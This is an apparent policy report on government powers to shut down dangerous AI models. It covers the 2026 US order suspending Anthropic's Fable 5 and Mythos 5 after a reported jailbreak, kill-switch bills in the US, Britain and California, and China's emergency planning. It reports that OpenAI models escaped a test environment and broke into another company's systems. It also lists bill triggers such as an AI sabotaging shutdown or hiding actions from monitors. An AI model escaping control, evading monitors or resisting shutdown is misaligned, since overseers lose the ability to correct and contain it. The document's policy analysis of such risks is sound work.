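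Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter named the two models, not particular outputs. The department has said before that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and users of Fable 5 see only its answers. The government might reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of those answers, a method called distillation. But engineers can also work back from an ordinary program to something like its source code, and the rules on foreigners inside the United States still exempt such programs.

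No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal-software company, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order because its developers in Canada could no longer work. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Nobody had the time or a continuing reason to test the government's power in court, so the government kept it even though it may be unlawful.

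Democratic legitimacy helped speed up the decision through the 2018 act, which fits the earlier argument that a democracy can do its slow debating in advance. But Congress had written the act for a different problem and hadn't decided whether officials should be able to recall an AI model. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

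### Whether the danger was serious

Trump's adviser David Sacks gave the government's account the next day, saying that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak and that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another source told Axios that the company had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

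Anthropic's sources gave a different account of the same calls, saying that officials gave no details of the threat when they set the 90-minute deadline and that the company never refused to fix anything. Politico, drawing mainly on officials, reported that Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to pulling the model. Both accounts may be accurate, since officials who wanted the model offline within the hour could have taken a request for information as a refusal.

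Anthropic also disputed the danger. It later reported that several weaker models, including one from China, could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single attack demonstration in Amazon's report. These tests need outside support because Anthropic had a great deal to lose. Private investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it had just filed to go public. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the research, also thought the order was disproportionate, and dozens of other experts signed an open letter against it, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris got the research from Anthropic, but nobody on the government's side published anything that contradicts her reading.

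The best argument for the order starts with Anthropic's own statement that the abilities of Mythos were too dangerous for general release. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and within days of the launch officials heard that researchers had got round them. The officials had reason to worry and little time to establish how far the researchers had got. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless describes a sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because the government stops the export first and settles the technical merits later.

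That argument is reasonable for the evening of 12 June but gets weaker with each day the order stayed in force. If the bypass gave users only what other models already offered, as the published evidence suggests, suspending two models while leaving the others on sale protected nobody. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos. That could justify the order only if the bypass unlocked abilities at that level, and Anthropic says it did not.

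Critics suspected that the order was politically motivated. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given a US business, and Anthropic sued. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute.

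Some security worries predated Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the NSA had already been pushing for emergency controls because Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on the list it had cleared with the government. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, although Anthropic said officials never raised this in their calls about the order. These worries would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was not available to the public.

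The letter gave no reasons, so outsiders, including other AI companies that wanted to know what to avoid, couldn't tell whether it came from a grudge or a real fear of Chinese access. The government had some excuse for secrecy, since details of a bypass can help attackers. But Just Security suggests that the department could have described the type of threat and what a company must do about it without publishing the method.

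### A request that failed and an order that worked

The 90-minute deadline passed at about 2:30 p.m. with both models still running. Lutnick's letter arrived almost three hours later, and Anthropic complied that evening, though it thought the order was wrong and was already fighting the same administration in court. The letter added legal force and the threat of prosecution to what officials had been asking for all afternoon. In the compliance model set out earlier, felt obligation hardly matters in this case, because the penalty was large and anyone with an account could see whether Fable 5 was still available.

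With more trust between the government and Anthropic, the company might have met the first deadline, which would have taken the models offline about seven and a half hours sooner. Those hours would matter a great deal if a model were copying itself onto other computers, but very little for a weakness that had been open to the public for three days.

Anthropic may also have complied partly out of principle. In its statement, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and Amodei had argued for such a power days before the letter arrived. A company that rejected any government right to intervene might have asked a judge to suspend the order that same night. This motive can't be separated from fear of the penalties, since both were reasons to comply.

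The order required nothing of the public, and public opinion of it is hard to establish because the nearest polls concern the Pentagon dispute. In February, Morning Consult (2026) found 45% of Americans against using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply and 35% in favour. In March, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* found that almost half of voters sided with Anthropic against Hegseth. But compelling a company to serve the military is very different from stopping it selling something dangerous, and in a Johns Hopkins University poll that May, large majorities wanted several kinds of AI regulation. Trump might well have had popular support for the order if he had explained it.

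The order also seems to have made later requests more effective. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to hold back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI limited them to a small group of vetted partners without receiving a letter like Lutnick's. OpenAI said it was helping to build a repeatable process under the June executive order, so fear may not be the only reason it complied. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made clear that he did not think much of the process. Companies had now seen what might follow a refusal, and fear of punishment gets compliance faster than trust does, though probably less reliably. A company that expects punishment has a reason to tell the government less about its models, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank,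 warned in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

### Customers and allies

The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find a replacement over a weekend, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. The organisations that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own software also lost access, which left some of the people defending against cyberattacks without the tool for two weeks. On 26 June the government restored access for a group of US organisations that run and protect critical infrastructure. Foreign partners were still waiting for access when the government withdrew the controls.

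Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the foreign users, lost access while it was evaluating the models. The order shut out one of the few expert bodies that could have independently checked the US government's claims.

Foreign politicians reacted more to the US government's power to take the models offline than to the flaw. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". In *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* (2026), a data-centre investor predicted that the order would discourage building large training sites outside the United States, because Washington could bar the use of any model trained there.

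*The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order should not be read as an attack on Europe. The models were off in the United States too, and the effect on allies was most likely a by-product of export law, the only legal tool available that quickly. This is probably right about the motive, but the allies had not been told the reason. A week earlier, the administration had also issued a memorandum insisting that no company should be able to disable AI systems on which US forces depend. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the administration then made Anthropic cut off allied governments in the same way.

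The order could make it harder for the US government to respond to later emergencies. It could stop two models with one letter because a single US company controlled access to them. If other countries respond by building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, the government will be able to stop fewer of the world's advanced systems this way. In a real emergency, Washington might also need allied governments to shut down copies of a model on their territory based on intelligence it could not fully share, and the June 2026 order gives them more reason to ask for the evidence first.

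### Eighteen days to withdrawal

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible for any current model. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), included questions about what evidence he had, what criteria he would use for lifting the order and who would decide.

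The government eventually settled for much less than a model that nobody could jailbreak. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

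Lutnick's wording implied that the models had changed, not that the order had been a mistake. If Anthropic's account of the flaw is right, the government took 18 days to undo an overreaction and never admitted it. If the officials were right, 18 days was fairly quick for fixing a real weakness. The government could have settled this by publishing its evaluation. Publishing a standard at the start might also have shortened the outage by showing Anthropic's engineers what they had to build, although they would still have needed some of that time to train and test the filter.

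It isn't clear that democratic accountability did much to end the order. The lawsuit was a week old, and no judge had ruled on it. Congress had asked questions but had not passed anything. In South Korea, a vote of the legislature required the president to back down, but no US rule set an end date for Lutnick's letter, which applied "until further notice". Private negotiation ended the order. Both sides wanted a deal. The administration had reason to because, in Rozenshtein's view, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the US AI industry. Public criticism from experts and allies may have added to that pressure. A smaller company that mattered less to the economy might have waited much longer.

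Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic also agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if it failed to keep these commitments. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the executive order of 2 June had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Four weeks later, Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department or risk losing its best products again. Congress had not voted on these terms, which bills for a statutory process would replace. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile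 and warned that it undercut AI safety and governance around the world.

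## Proposed laws for shutting down dangerous AI systems

The Commerce Department used an export control law to take Anthropic's models offline. A legislature could instead decide in advance when officials may shut down an AI system, who may use that power, and against whom. An official could then act within hours in an emergency, because the slow work of democratic debate and consent would already be done, much as Britain drew up its wartime food plans in the 1930s.

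Advance consent gives a power less legitimacy when the power is vague. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US legal research institute, found more than 130 standby powers that a president can use after declaring a national emergency. Most require little more than a signature, according to Healy's *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*. Congress agreed to all of them at some point, but its members can't have agreed to uses they never imagined. The June order was vague in the same way.

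In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, one of them unreleased, had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills.

Days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on shutting down AI models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. They were quick partly because they had started early. The draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, ten days before he introduced the bill.

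### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The bill would cover AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. It would apply to companies that run such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The homeland security secretary, acting through the director of the federal cyber defence agency CISA, would have to update these definitions every year.

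The thresholds keep the group small, which makes an order easier to deliver and enforce. But a start-up with a powerful model and few customers would fall outside them. A new model in its first year might too, if judges applied the revenue test to each model separately. A company that only published a model's files for download would probably not be covered either, although the secretary, when updating the definitions, has to consider how companies release their models.

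Covered companies would have to remain able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut it down completely. They would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That is a long time in a sudden emergency, since the June order lasted only 18 days.

The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

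- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario, and its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own model weights without permission.

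Only one kind of incident requires deaths or damage. A system that hid a single action from a monitor would qualify even if nobody came to harm, and the phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" could describe many ordinary malfunctions. The main limit on the secretary is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The bill sensibly excludes anything that happens during structured testing, because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests on purpose. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to both the June and the July events, but it is doubtful that the text covers either. In July, OpenAI's models broke out during an internal evaluation, so the company could have claimed the exclusion. The government would then have had to argue that an escaped model is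 no longer being tested. In June, the worry was that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or killed anyone, so officials would have had to argue that a model answering a forbidden question is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend.

The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement, so the bill adds no veto points. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify its users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then check compliance through audits, inspections or remote data, which would raise p, the chance of detection in the compliance model set out earlier. The secretary would also have to report each order to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

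The bill sets no end date for an order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. In June, these rules would have given Anthropic a formal answer within a week, an improvement on a letter that applied "until further notice", but the answer would have come from the same official who gave the order.

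The secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order, after notice and a hearing. The limit for other violations is $2 million a day. A company that barely qualifies, with $500 million a year from its AI system, would lose about $1.4 million in sales on each day of a shutdown, far less than the maximum fine. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would lose more in sales each day by obeying than it would pay in fines for refusing, so the fine alone would not be enough to make it comply. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order, and refusing could damage the company's reputation. Lutnick's letter in June also threatened criminal penalties, which the bill does not include.

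The bill's 30-day correction period could matter more than the size of the fine. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed during an emergency because of a technical defect would therefore have a month to fix it. The bill requires the secretary to make rules about shutdown capability, but it doesn't require anyone to practise a shutdown.

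Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That requirement would fall on only a few companies, and voters who support it may feel differently about a shutdown that takes away a tool they use at work.

### Britain's last-resort powers

British MPs took up the idea before the July incident. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, whose new rules cover data centres and large IT providers. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and also supports the American bill, published the text as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. The amendment would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems used in them, in "an AI security or operational emergency". Parliament would be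 consenting to the power before ministers had defined it.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes a proposal that would require data-centre operators to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to give operators as much notice as possible, and they could challenge a shutdown decision in the High Court. After an incident, they would have to take measures to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before resuming. H.R. 9917 requires no exercises and sets no conditions for restarting. The exercises in the MPs' proposal would provide some of the advance preparation that Mengesha and colleagues found necessary.

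Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including Labour left-wingers and a former Conservative science minister, but the government didn't, and in the summer the Commons passed the bill without it. Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) shows that he also tried to remove a power that would let a minister change, by regulation, the rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny for a code of practice. Parliament's advance consent to a power means little if the minister who holds it can later change its conditions.

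The government rejected the kill switch in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, gives the government's reason, which was that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same system remained available or companies developed it elsewhere. This is a fair objection to a British shutdown of a model like Fable 5, which an American company can serve worldwide from American computers. It is weaker if a hostile system is attacking British hospitals from a British data centre, because then the local copy is doing the damage. And if every government reasoned this way, none would switch off its own share of a system that had spread.

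Closing a single data centre might not stop a dangerous model, because companies run copies of the same model in many data centres and shift the work between them when one fails. It would also cut off customers, such as banks and shops, that have nothing to do with the danger. H.R. 9917 avoids both problems by giving the order to the company that controls all the copies, but that works only while the company does control them. If a model had copied itself onto machines rented under a false name, the order would have to go to whoever owned the machines, and the British version would be more useful, so a government worried about both cases needs both powers.

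Mark Boost, head of the British cloud provider Civo, welcomed the proposal but told ITPro that it solves only half the problem, because foreign technology companies already hold what amounts to a kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument, since he sells a British alternative. Still, the June order had shown that Washington had a power over British users that British ministers lacked over a foreign developer.

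The government instead tabled its own amendment on 19 October to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Better detection would help in any emergency, but it would not let ministers stop a dangerous system once inspectors had found it.

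Veto points had little to do with this result. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs rejected other new clauses by large margins, including one on hostile states by 258 votes to 151. A government with that kind of majority could have added a shutdown power whenever it liked. It considered the idea and decided against it, so the power is missing by choice, not because the government was slow.

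### California's recommendations

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California released recommendations for a stronger state law. He had asked for them in an executive order in September, and four outside experts advised on them, among them the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The state's release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), makes three proposals:

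- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more safety incidents and develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

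Two laws that Newsom had recently signed would provide some of the administrative structure. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors.

Unlike anything in the American and British bills, the proposed cap would take effect before a dangerous model exists. It would be harder to enforce than a shutdown, because nobody outside a company can see how much of the company's next model an AI system is designing. The plan therefore depends on the auditors, who would have to be inside the companies more or less continuously.

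California can reach the developers more easily than most national governments, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. But its voters would be authorising a shutdown that might affect users in every other state and country. Foreign politicians complained of this after the June order, and a governor would have an even weaker claim than a president to decide for people abroad. Newsom called on Congress to adopt the plan, or at least to treat it as a minimum.

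Newsom's AI safety proposal is so far only a set of recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### How much the government must prove

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates attacked the bill as too weak.

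| Proposal | Who decides | What must come first | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | One of four listed incidents | Introduced 23 July, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline released 19 November |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Under revision since October |
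| British amendments | A minister | An AI security or operational emergency | Rejected by the government in September |
| California's plan | The state | An emergency | Legislation promised from January |

The court hearing in Anthropic's draft need not take long, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours when a case is urgent enough. The standard of proof is the greater obstacle. The government would probably have failed to meet it in June, which would have prevented a mistake if the outside specialists who played down the flaw were right. Under the same standard, officials also could not have acted on the OpenAI incident, in which models that had escaped a test broke into another company but caused no catastrophe. As the target of the June order, Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high standard.

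A high legal threshold is also hard to meet when a shutdown would do the most good. A system that has begun to copy itself may be easy to stop in its first hour, when there is the least evidence of what it will do. H.R. 9917 deals with this problem better than Anthropic's draft, because hiding from a monitor or resisting a shutdown is a warning sign that an official can establish before anyone is harmed.

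Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for risk managers, makes a related criticism of California's plan and the SAFE AI Act, a proposal by three members of the House. "Emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" require judgement, and the published summaries of the two proposals don't specify what evidence would meet these standards, so whoever holds the power would have to decide that under pressure. Bureau of AI also notes that a company has to know how long its shutdown takes and what will stop working during it. California's verified protocols would presumably force companies to find out.

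Legislators could list observable events as triggers, as H.R. 9917 does, and add a general clause with a shorter time limit for anything they failed to foresee. An official relying on the general clause would have to return to the legislature or a court within days. The general clause would help because no legislature can write a perfect trigger for events that haven't happened yet, which was Carl Schmitt's objection to emergency laws in general.

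### Four and a half months

By early December, about four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, neither country had a law that allowed officials to shut down an AI model on safety grounds. After passing a conscription law in 1917, Canada took about as long to make its first call-ups. Democratic lawmaking looks far too slow for an emergency that lasts a week.

The count needs some care, because Britain's government said no and an American election took up part of the autumn. Officials could also still act in the meantime, since the Commerce Department could have sent another letter like the one in June. So far, the delay has mostly meant going without the definitions, appeals and drills that would make a shutdown more accurate and easier to reverse. It would do much more harm if a model escaped and was beyond the reach of an export letter.

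In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Karen Kornbluh (2026), a former US ambassador to the OECD, argues that delay in controlling AI is dangerous. She thinks that the AI industry's voluntary promises have failed, and that Congress's usual method of passing a loosely worded law and leaving an independent agency to fill in the details no longer works either. Industry influence and slow procedure had already weakened that method, and the Supreme Court has now let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of the law. She wants statutes with specific duties and firm deadlines, and default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline, an approach Congress once used for hazardous waste.

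Her proposal speeds up the agencies, but Congress would still have to pass the statute, which could be difficult even with a friendlier legislature. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. That preference seems inconsistent with the June order, one of the harshest actions any government has taken against an AI company. It makes more sense if the president objects to rules that bind the government as well as the companies. A White House that can already stop a model with an unpublished letter gains little from a law that adds a list of triggers and a right of appeal.

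Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further than Lieu. He and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's office. The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. In a Senate floor speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" that demanded "immediate and bold action" from Congress. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that only the president can formally declare one, so the speech changed no law, and no vote followed it. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January.

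The emergency Sanders declared covers threats to jobs, privacy, democracy and children's well-being as well as human survival, and he said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Some of these harms are serious, but most would unfold over years, which gives a government time to deal with them through ordinary legislation. Sanders asked for ordinary legislation, and used the word "emergency" to hurry Congress along.

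### Emergencies declared too early

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that growing alarm about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. His Cato Institute colleague Juan Londono adds in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's existing power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free expression.

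Past emergencies give them some support. Hungary's government kept renewing its emergency for years, and Yoon declared one over a budget dispute and impeachment motions. If officials raise the alarm over every jailbreak, companies and the public will also be less inclined to believe them when a model really is out of control, and a government may have to rely on their trust alone when the evidence is secret.

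Supporters of shutdown laws can reply that the government already has this power in a worse form. A law that lists the triggers and provides an appeal would be narrower than an "is informed" letter that gives no reasons. This argument is weaker for H.R. 9917, because the bill would leave the export rules unchanged. An official who couldn't show a covered incident could use the letter again. To limit the government as well as the companies, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to order a model offline for safety reasons.

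Frazier and Kornbluh worry about opposite mistakes, and a law can guard against both by specifying carefully what happens when nobody acts. Kornbluh's default rules would take effect if officials did nothing. The Cato Institute has proposed the reverse for presidential emergencies, which would lapse after about 20 days unless Congress approved them. This resembles Bruce Ackerman's proposal to require rising majorities for renewal, but is simpler. H.R. 9917 has the least defensible default, because an order stays in force if the secretary does not act. Even scholars who defend emergency measures in the Yale Journal on Regulation do so only on the condition that courts review them and they have clear end dates.

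A shutdown order could expire after, say, 14 days unless the secretary published reasons and a court or Congress agreed to extend it. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to defend his June order in court four days before he withdrew it. The rule would not slow the government's response on the first night. But a company might wait out the 14 days instead of repairing the model, and a court could let a dangerous system back online because the evidence was too secret or too technical for it to assess.

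For any of these deadlines to be useful, someone must also understand the evidence quickly enough. Kornbluh reports that the government's AI testing centre, whose researchers checked Fable 5's new safeguards in June, has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs.

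## China's central emergency planning for AI

China has no law on shutting down dangerous AI models either, but since 2024 its regulators have been extending its national emergency system, designed for epidemics and earthquakes, to cover AI. Its leaders can act without winning a vote, so China shows how far a centralised state prepares for an AI emergency when no legislature can block its plans.

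### One Plan, Three Systems

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the Chinese government organised emergency management under a formula called "One Plan, Three Systems". Governments at every level write their own contingency plans, which together make up the "One Plan". The three systems are the bodies that respond, the procedures they follow and the laws that authorise them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) credits this framework with clear responsibilities and fast mobilisation of resources.

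China's main emergency law is the Emergency Response Law of 2007, revised in 2024. It covers four phases of work, which are preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding. Local governments normally lead at first, and Beijing steps in if an emergency is severe enough or crosses provincial borders. The first hours of a response are therefore less centralised than they look from abroad.

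China updated its national emergency plan in February 2025. Gong (2025) explains that it covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security events, with one four-level scale for warnings and another for responses. The plan lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas for mass monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, but AI is not a separate category of emergency. An AI-designed pathogen would presumably be a public health event, but a runaway system that blacked out a city might be an accident or a public security event, and different officials handle each.

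The detailed work on AI has gone to TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide*, the committee published a draft emergency guide for generative AI in December 2024, took comments for 13 days and adopted the final version in September 2025.

The guide applies the four phases to companies that offer AI services. They should set up a response team, hold drills and monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. When something goes wrong, they should grade the incident, contain it by suspending the service or retraining the model, notify regulators and audit their response afterwards. The grade depends on the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. One example of the top grade is large-scale AI misinformation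 that threatens national security. The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that the guide doesn't mention loss of control.

### What binds a developer

| Document | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Services that could influence public opinion must register and pass a security assessment before release |
| Incident reporting measures, November 2025 | Binding | Operators must report serious network incidents within hours |
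| Cybersecurity Law, revised October 2025 | Binding, but its new AI article adds no duties for companies | The state will improve its monitoring of AI risks |
| Basic security requirements, April 2025 | Recommended standard that gives criteria for the assessment | Tests for 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination and individual rights |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, updated 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | Describes loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction |
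| TC260 emergency guide, September 2025 | Guidance | Response teams, drills, suspension of services |
| AI agent guidelines, May 2026 | Government policy guidelines | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents |

The dangers closest to a sudden AI emergency appear mostly in China's non-binding documents, while its binding rules deal mainly with forbidden content and network security. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the standards reflect leaders' concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable, and that it's unclear how far companies will follow them.

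In 2026 China's planning addressed loss of control more directly. The five-year plan published in March calls for a risk management system covering an AI system's whole life, including safety monitoring and emergency response, as The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports. The May guidelines, from the CAC and two other agencies, cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They list "operational loss of control" among the risks and call for users to keep the final decision, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control, and in September TC260 issued a third version of its framework.

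That same month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to swiftly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), so he probably did not think the existing documents amounted to one.

### A blackout caused by a Chinese model

Suppose a Chinese company sells an AI agent to the public, and the agent breaks into the control systems of a provincial power grid and causes blackouts. The reporting measures set these deadlines for a major incident, as Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025) and Morgan Lewis' *China issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework* (2025) set out:

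| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid company, as an operator of critical infrastructure | The department protecting its sector, and the police | 1 hour | They inform national authorities within 30 minutes |
| AI developer, as an ordinary network operator | The provincial CAC | 4 hours | It informs the national CAC within 1 hour |
| Any central government agency affected | Its own cybersecurity department | 2 hours | It informs the CAC within 1 hour |

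Beijing should therefore hear from the grid company within an hour and a half, and from the developer within five hours. These deadlines are much shorter than American ones. California gives large developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days.

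But the Chinese measures concern networks, not AI models. DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) explains that the measures cover only incidents that harm networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them. Software defects count as causes, so the blackout would qualify. The developer might still argue that it happened on the grid company's network, not its own. If the model had helped somebody make a pathogen, there might be no reportable network incident, and the warning would have to come through hospitals.

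It is much less clear who could order the agent shut down. The company can suspend it, as the TC260 guide recommends. The Cyberspace Administration of China's interim measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), let regulators order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Those measures exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover an unreleased model that escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major public security event. That could slow a spreading system, but it would also cut off everyone else in the area.

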